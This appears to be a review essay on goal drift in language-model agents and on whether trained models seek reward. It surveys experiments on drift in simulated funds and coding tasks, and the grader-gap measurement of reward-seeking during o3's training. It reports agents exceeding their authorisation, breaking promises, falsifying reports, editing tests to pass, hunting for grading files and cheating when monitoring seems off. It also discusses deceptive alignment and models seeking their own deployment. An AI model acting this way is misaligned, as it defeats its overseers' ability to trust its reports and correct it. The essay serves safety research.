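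Some newer harnesses allow larger changes. Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Harness*, report that Gemini completed two more Pokémon games, one of them without losing a battle, and that in the hardest stages it began to revise its strategy through its own memory. A later blog post by Karten with the same title describes a version for puzzle games in which a separate model call rereads the record of play, corrects the agent's notes, and can also rewrite the system prompt during play. An agent's assigned goal is usually in the system prompt, so a careless rewrite could give the agent a different goal without changing its weights.

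### A fund manager under pressure

Nobody intended Gemini's notes to mislead it, but researchers have also deliberately tried to move agents away from their assigned goals and measured the drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. In each simulated quarter, the agent could look up information and buy or sell shares. The two goals required different shares, so the researchers could measure drift from the agent's trades without asking about its motives.

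In the pressure test, the agent received news articles and emails that favoured the other goal. For example, an agent told to minimise emissions might read that a pension fund urgently needed higher returns. None of the messages contained a direct instruction to change goals.

The researchers compared each agent with a baseline run that contained no pressure. If $\phi_b$ and $\phi_e$ are the shares of the available budget that went into goal-aligned stocks in the baseline and in the test, then

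$$GD_{\text{actions}} = \max(0,\; \phi_b - \phi_e).$$

For example, an agent that invests 80% of its budget in line with its goal in the baseline and 60% under pressure has a drift score of 0.2.

All four models in the study date from 2024. When the system prompt only stated that the goal was profit, their scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, and the more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most. When the goal was emissions, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. Telling the agent that the stated goal was its "one and only goal" greatly reduced drift in every case. Some of the original drift may therefore have been a reasonable interpretation of a vague instruction, since a fund manager would normally care what the fund's investors think.

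Arike and colleagues also tested whether a subgoal could turn into a lasting goal. They told the agent that its overall goal was to minimise emissions, but that it should first pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size. The agent then had to notice that it had reached the threshold, sell its high-emission shares and buy cleaner ones. Here the researchers also measured drift through inaction. If $\psi_e$ and $\psi_b$ are the shares of the final portfolio still in stocks that suit the temporary goal, in the test and in the baseline, then

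$$GD_{\text{inaction}} = \max(0,\; \psi_e - \psi_b).$$

Drift increased with the time that agents had spent pursuing profit. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, even after 64 steps of pursuing profit, and only occasionally failed to sell old ones. Failing to sell was generally more common than buying the wrong shares, but it is weak evidence of a new goal because an agent can keep old investments through neglect.

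### Pursuing a goal or copying a pattern

Having the system prompt far back in the context does not by itself explain an agent's drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token, drift was much lower in nearly every case.

Arike and colleagues then kept the incoming messages from that phase but replaced all the agent's replies with random strings. If an agent continues the pattern of its earlier replies, it should keep producing nonsense and fail to trade. The more nonsense the context contained, the worse the agents did, and the models that had drifted most in the original test tended to be the most affected. They conclude that pattern-matching is the main cause of drift, although they call this test only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

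The random strings complicate any claim that these agents acquired a goal. We wouldn't say that an agent wants to produce nonsense because it repeats nonsense it has already produced. An agent that keeps buying profitable shares may also be repeating its earlier behavior, even though that behavior looks more sensible.

The agents' statements about their goals offer some evidence on the other side. At the end of the test that combined goal switching with pressure, GPT-4o mini stated a goal that conflicted with its assigned one in most runs, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. Across the models, these statements closely tracked the drift in their trades. But a model's answer depends on the same text as its trades, so both could come from continuing a pattern in that text.

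A version of the rat experiment in which the water was moved could help to distinguish the two. Researchers could wait until an agent had drifted towards low emissions, then tell it that a clean company whose shares it often bought had become a heavy polluter. An agent pursuing low emissions should sell those shares, whereas one only copying its earlier trades might keep buying them.

### Taking over from a weaker agent

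Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models. These included GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, all from 2025. Their main drift score describes the state of the portfolio at each step:

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\left(\frac{B_{\text{system}}^{(t)} - B_{\text{misaligned}}^{(t)}}{B_{\text{total}}^{(t)}}\right),$$

where $B_{\text{system}}$ is the amount invested in line with the goal, $B_{\text{misaligned}}$ is the amount invested against it, and $B_{\text{total}}$ is the total budget. An agent with 60% in the right stocks, 20% in the wrong ones and 20% in cash scores $0.5 - 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.3$. Cash therefore counts half as much as a wrong investment. An agent can return to a score of zero by correcting its portfolio, which the cumulative score in the earlier study did not allow.

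With profit as the goal and the stronger prompt, every newer model showed essentially no drift over 30 steps of pressure. Menon and colleagues then gave each model a transcript in which GPT-4o mini had drifted during those 30 steps, presented as the model's own history, and let it continue for another 10. Several models that had been steady on their own now drifted too.

Another test, goal reversal, used no transcript from a weaker agent. A model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers edited the original system prompt to call for low emissions, without sending a message to announce the change. They counted a model as having switched if its average drift from the profit goal exceeded 0.8 over the next 10 steps.

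| Model | 30 steps under pressure | After taking over a drifted transcript | After the system prompt changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Steady | Returns to the assigned goal | Adopts the new goal |
| GPT-5 mini | Steady | Returns to the assigned goal | Adopts the new goal |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | Steady | Usually names the right goal but pursues it imperfectly | Usually adopts the new goal |
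| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | Steady | Usually names the right goal but pursues it imperfectly | Adopts the new goal |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard | Steady | Typically takes up some drift | Keeps the old goal |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, standard | Steady | Takes up the drift | Adopts the new goal |
| Qwen3-235B | Steady | Takes up the drift | Keeps the old goal |

The "thinking" versions reason in text before they act, which seems to have helped them detect the conflict between their history and their instructions. Results varied a lot between runs, so small differences in the text could determine whether a model recovered.

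Researchers testing for a new goal in sense 3 would need to copy one agent's memory into another, and the takeover test comes close to that experiment. Models with the same weights and assigned goal behaved differently depending on which agent's transcript they had read, so the transcript must have caused the difference. Starting again without the transcript amounts to clearing the agent's memory.

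It is less clear whether the newer models took up low emissions because the transcript contained GPT-4o mini's trades, because it contained approval of those trades, or both. Once an agent drifted, the simulation sent it messages praising its new direction. The newer models had not drifted when they played from the beginning, so they had never received such praise.

Under goal reversal, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit after the instruction to do so was removed from the system prompt. Their record of past play apparently sustained the goal, although the continuing pressure also favoured profit at that stage and may have contributed. Because they had been assigned this goal earlier, the result is evidence that text can preserve a goal, not that an agent invented one.

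Menon and colleagues also repeated the goal-switching test with the goals reversed, making low emissions the temporary goal and profit the final one. Newer models consistently recognised when to switch, but Qwen3-235B and both versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 still drifted noticeably after a temporary phase of 32 steps. When the models continued a GPT-4o mini transcript that included this phase, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift. The others generally put new money into profitable shares but failed to sell their existing holdings. As in the earlier study, this looks more like an incomplete switch to profit than continued pursuit of low emissions.

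The weight a model gives to the system prompt over later messages does not seem to fully explain why some models drift more than others. Menon and colleagues tested this explanation by following the system prompt's profit instruction with a user message that asked for low emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini obeyed the system prompt in every run, which fits their steadiness elsewhere. Qwen3-235B obeyed it next most often, although it had drifted readily. Both versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly followed the user.

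Drift also depends on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, the system prompt told agents to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, but they were under pressure to treat the most seriously ill first. Drift was the fraction of possible misordered pairs of patients that agents actually misordered. When models took over a transcript in which an agent had already drifted, only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue leaves less room for confusion than managing a portfolio.

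### Drifting towards values from training

An agent that departs from its instructions may be acting on a preference it already had. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* with GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1. Each agent completed 12 programming tasks under a rule that favoured one value over another, such as speed over security. The code contained comments supporting the other value.

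GPT-5 mini, which had been steady as a fund manager, broke the rule in every run by the ninth task when the rule favoured speed and the comments favoured security. It drifted little when the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 also drifted towards privacy much more readily than away from it, but Grok Code Fast 1 drifted the other way.

This asymmetry suggests that training had already given the models a preference for security or privacy, which the comments brought out. If so, the drift is a new goal only in sense 1, although violations tended to become more common as the comments accumulated in the agent's context. Some comments were also much more forceful than the emails in the trading simulation. One announced a mandatory privacy rule, effective immediately, that a human programmer might well have obeyed.

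More recent models also exceed their instructions in service of their assigned task. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) examined 600 runs in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Qwen models exceeded their authorisation. Three language models judged that 85.4% of the first violations advanced the task and showed no sign of a simple error, and that a further 12.0% advanced the task but also showed signs of error.

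These are mostly new subgoals in sense 2. They show how an agent can do something its instructions forbid while its final goal stays the same. The 600 runs include only those in which the agent had drifted, so the percentages describe what the violations were like, not how often they occur.

### Memory with feedback and memory without it

Text memory can improve an agent's performance considerably, but most of the strongest results come from agents that receive feedback. In the banking experiment by Tablan and colleagues, the agents wrote their rules only after learning whether they had succeeded. Mistral Large's success rate rose to 1.6 times the baseline with this feedback alone, and to 2.6 times when it also received corrections after failures. The baseline agent could search the same bank policies but kept nothing between attempts, and its success rate stayed flat.

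The harness discarded anything the agent tried to save mid-conversation, to keep confident mistakes out of its memory. Gemini's Pokémon notes had no such protection. But the banking experiment did not include agents that wrote notes without any verdict, so we can't tell from it how much notes would have helped or harmed such agents.

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour et al., 2026) compared memory with changes to the weights. The model Qwen3.5-9B attempted a series of related tasks in each of four environments, including a code repository and a simulated laboratory. An agent that kept nothing from earlier attempts succeeded 28.8% of the time. With past attempts and their outcomes in its context, it succeeded 49.4% of the time, and updating its weights as well raised this to 51.6%.

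The agents with past attempts in context looked up less information about their surroundings, but they also often failed to inspect the current task or check their work. These failures resemble Gemini's tendency to repeat itself in long contexts, although here the agents benefited overall. Updating the weights helped restore the habits of inspecting and checking. Like the banking agents, these agents relied on feedback to get better at an assigned job.

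An agent without such feedback still observes the results of its actions. Gemini observed that the guard had not moved, but treated this as a reason to keep looking for tea. The observation alone was not enough to identify which of its beliefs was wrong.

Approval given in text also makes it less clear whether an agent is receiving feedback. The praise in the trading simulation was not a score and never changed any weights, but it showed the agent that somebody liked what it was doing. The clearest evidence of drift without such encouragement comes from Arike and colleagues' goal-switching test without pressure, where GPT-4o mini drifted after 16 steps under the temporary goal.

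### Agents that set their own tasks

In all these experiments, somebody assigned the agent a goal. Some researchers have instead built agents that choose what to do. The agent in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) receives prompts and feedback from users, but writes its own tasks and keeps a long-term memory.

*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) went further by giving agents no task. It tested four models from 2025, including Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5. The system prompt told each agent that it could do what it wanted. Whenever an agent finished a reply, the harness immediately started it again, and the reply became the agent's private note to itself. Each agent also had a store of memories that lasted across cycles.

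If such an agent decided to study prime numbers, wrote this goal in its memory, and kept returning to it for many cycles, it would have a lasting objective that nobody specified and that it pursued without reward. Of the agents described so far, it would come closest to the imagined stone-piler.

A sceptic could still place the project under sense 2, as a subgoal of following instructions, because the prompt told the agent to choose something to explore. Researchers could test this by removing that instruction after the agent had chosen its project, while leaving its notes in place. If the agent carried on, the notes would be sustaining the project without the instruction.

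They could also restart the agent many times with empty notes. If it nearly always chose prime numbers again, the choice would mostly reflect a preference from training, and the notes would only help it continue. If it chose a different project each time but stuck to whichever one it wrote down, the content of its objective would depend much more on its notes than on its weights.

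## Whether models pursue reward when none is given

Almost everything an agent does in training is scored. If training makes the agent want high scores for their own sake, it might keep trying to score well after the scoring stops, even when it has no assigned task. It would then pursue whatever it thinks would score well, and that could change in deployment even though its weights do not. Researchers disagree about whether training produces agents like this.

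### The case that reward is not the goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that trained models mostly do not pursue reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it earns a lot of reward and would reliably choose getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. A cleaning robot of this kind would rather raise its score than put rubbish in the bin.

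Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it bins some rubbish. Each press strengthens the computations that led up to it, probably those for spotting rubbish and picking it up. The robot may later learn what the button does, but training has never strengthened a tendency to act in order to get the button pressed, so Turner sees no reason for the robot to seize it. The robot even has a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would train the robot to care about button presses, and it would then bin less rubbish.

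Some theorems guarantee that, under certain conditions, a reinforcement learning algorithm will eventually find the policy that earns the most reward. Turner argues that real agents don't meet these conditions because they cannot try everything. For example, if a robot never presses a button that would give it reward, training never reinforces pressing it.

Ringer reaches the same conclusion with a shorter argument, which is that the model never sees the reward, so any goal it learns must be something else. This doesn't follow, because an agent can aim at something it never observes as long as it can represent it. For example, people work for a reputation that will outlive them. The argument is more convincing for agents that have no way to represent reward, such as the maze agents, since nothing in a picture of a maze refers to the program that scores the agent.

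### Agents that can represent reward

Some agents observe their reward and, like the bandit agents, rely on it to work out what to do. They lose that guidance when deployed without reward.

Other agents predict reward and plan with the predictions. Turner later added a note limiting the essay's claim to methods that adjust a policy directly, without learning a model of the world. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted in response to the essay, cites the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. PlaNet, which plans for the highest predicted reward, is a clear example. It would keep doing this if the real reward were switched off, because it plans using only its own predictions. But with fixed weights, those predictions reflect what earned reward in training, so changing the reward afterward would not change how PlaNet plans.

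Turner has argued that even an agent with foresight might avoid a large reward. Suppose an agent has always earned 1 point for raspberries and now enters a maze containing a blueberry worth 100. If it foresees that eating the blueberry would train it to seek blueberries, it may avoid the blueberry so that it keeps collecting raspberries. Critics reply that an agent that can predict this could also predict the 100 points, and that a planner that ranks plans by predicted reward would go for the blueberry. The two sides seem to have different agents in mind, one that values raspberries and one that values predicted reward. In deployment with fixed weights, eating the blueberry could not change what Turner's agent values, so the agent would no longer have this reason to avoid it.

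Language models pose a more serious problem for the 2022 argument. Their pretraining data describes reward, unit tests and automated graders, so reinforcement learning can reinforce thoughts about reward from the start. Turner has since acknowledged this and now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, though he still does not expect it from ordinary training.

### The grader gap

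In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (July 2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, present a way to measure how far a model aims at reward. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it has a concept of its grader and acts on its beliefs about what that grader rewards. The grader can be whatever scores the model in training, an evaluator in a test, or a monitor in deployment.

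This notion is broader than Turner's. It includes a model that seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. It excludes an agent that scores well without any concept of a grader, like the one in CoinRun.

Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that pursues its grader's approval behaves the same as one that pursues its developers' intentions whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what models believed about the grader. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, that presented an invented fact as true, and finetuned models on them. The documents described what the grader preferred but never showed a model acting on it, so the finetuned models had no such behaviour to copy.

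In early trials, the documents gave only one party's preference, and this didn't work. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from the documents that an EU regulation required a certain coding style, and inferred that the leadership must want that style too. So in the final version, one copy of a model learns that the grader prefers one style and users prefer the opposite, and a second copy learns the reverse.

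The researchers' summary of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), calls the resulting difference in behaviour the grader gap:

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

Here $f$ is some behaviour, such as using double quotes in code. The first term is how often the model does $f$ when it has learned that the grader $G$ prefers $f$ and the other party $D$ prefers the opposite. The second is how often it does $f$ when it has learned the reverse. A positive gap means the model tends to follow the grader's preference over $D$'s.

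In one of the honesty tests, a model needs a certain editing tool to finish a programming task, but to get access it must promise a supervisor never to use it. Let $f$ be breaking the promise. The researchers tested two checkpoints, or saved copies, from the training of OpenAI's model o3. The later checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time when it had learned the reverse. Its grader gap is $87 - 9 = 78$ percentage points, compared with $40 - 24 = 16$ for the earlier checkpoint.

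The later checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the higher rate before it learned anything from the documents. Believing that the grader rewarded task completion therefore changed its behavior little, while believing that the grader rewarded honesty made it mostly honest. In a second test, the model could falsify regulatory reports to avoid bad consequences. The gap in behavior between the two beliefs was again small for the earlier checkpoint and large for the later one.

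### The rise during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues also measured the gap for three neutral features of coding style at four points in o3's training. This part of the training was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. They compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law, and averaged the results over 14 coding tests. To compare features with different starting rates, they converted the rates to log odds, because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to change.

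The average gap in the grader's favour grew over training against all three other parties. When the documents set two of those parties against each other, the gap between them changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to everyone's preferences.

The increase was not uniform. In a test that combined coding with ethical dilemmas, the estimated probability that the gap between grader and users had grown was only 17%. The evidence also comes from a single training run of one model.

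Another possible explanation is that later checkpoints recalled the documents more often. Later checkpoints did mention the documents more in their reasoning, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only responses that recalled the preferences correctly. The average gap still very probably grew, but few of the remaining responses came from the earliest checkpoint.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, had found a related change in the same training run. The model increasingly reasoned about how somebody might be grading or monitoring it, even when the task did not mention this. Such reasoning differs from reward-seeking, because a model can think about a grader and then ignore it. The model's guesses about the grader could also be wrong. In one case, it speculated about a "hidden evaluation" that might catch it changing its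 answers to a survey.

### Testing the measure on models that cheat

If the grader gap measures reward-seeking, it should be larger in models that have learned to exploit their graders. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two such models. It had rewarded them for code that passed automated tests, and both had learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problems.

The average grader gap on one coding feature was 86 points for the model based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original model. For the model based on Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. This fits Redwood's impression that the model based on gpt-oss-120b had learned to seek reward more thoroughly. The documents never mentioned the exploits, so the larger gaps suggest a general tendency to satisfy the grader, not just a habit of editing tests.

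Højmark and colleagues also trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. On the other three tests, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to training that was too weak to overcome the original model's preference for the grader. They may be right, but a gap in the grader's favour still does not always identify what a model was last trained to pursue.

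### Beliefs that change in use

These results suggest that training can produce a general disposition to do whatever the model currently believes the grader rewards. The imagined robot that wanted "whatever my trainers want" worked the same way. If a model like this changes its mind about what the grader rewards, it will pursue something different, even if it receives no reward. This is a new goal in sense 2, since the model still wants to satisfy its grader and has only changed its belief about how to do so.

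However, the main experiments changed the models' beliefs by changing their weights, so they do not show that experience in deployment would have the same effect. The results also depend on the assumption that finetuning changed only the intended beliefs. Højmark and colleagues did not check this broadly by comparing the models' behavior on unrelated tasks before and after finetuning.

Another experiment in the same study put the preferences in the prompt instead of changing the weights. Both o3 checkpoints shifted towards whichever style was given as the grader's preference. When the preferences appeared in the user's message, the gap between grader and users was 56 points for the earlier checkpoint and 69 for the later one. The prompt also included an instruction to think carefully about each party's preferences, because the models often ignored those preferences without it.

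Højmark and colleagues do not trust this method for comparing models, because a model may recognise such a prompt as a test. Adding one line that encouraged the newer model GPT-5.5 to think about being tested turned its gaps in favour of the grader into small gaps against it. The method also did not show a consistent increase between the two o3 checkpoints. But the o3 results are good evidence for the narrower claim that text alone can redirect a model with fixed weights.

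The closest case to a belief acquired during use is in a transcript the researchers chose as an illustration. A model working on a programming task had a grading script hidden in its workspace, and it added an irrelevant piece of code to its answer because the script checked for it. Nobody had told the model to add that code, and without the script it would presumably have had no reason to. In tests designed to bring out such behaviour, the o3 checkpoints searched for grading files in roughly a quarter to a third of attempts where they had the tools to do so.

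### When nobody is grading

A deployed model may not detect that nobody is scoring it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found reasoning about graders or oversight in about 0.03% of the ChatGPT replies they sampled, counting only cases a person had confirmed. This shows that models sometimes reason about being graded during ordinary use, though the figure covers only reasoning they wrote down.

If a reward-seeking model believes that a grader is present, its behaviour may not change when the reward is switched off. For example, a coding model that expects hidden tests will try to pass them whether or not they exist. Højmark and colleagues argue that if a reward-seeking model becomes convinced there is no grader, its behaviour is no longer tied to what the developers intended, because it has no approval to seek. A model that sought approval only to protect another goal, as in deceptive alignment, could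 then pursue that goal instead.

A model's behavior may depend more on what it believes than on what it is told. In one set of tests in *Propensities Please* (2026), models never cheated in responses where they doubted a message saying their monitor was down.

Training might also produce motives that resemble reward-seeking but don't depend on a grader. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) gives the example of a model whose goal is to be deployed, whatever reward it gets. Such a model could still pursue that goal after the scoring stopped, by trying to behave in ways that would keep it in use.

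In a discussion of *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, one participant thinks that models with motives of this kind would probably behave in deployment much as they did in training. This is plausible when deployment resembles training, as it often does for a coding assistant. It is less reassuring for a model that works alone for days and gradually concludes that nobody will check the result.
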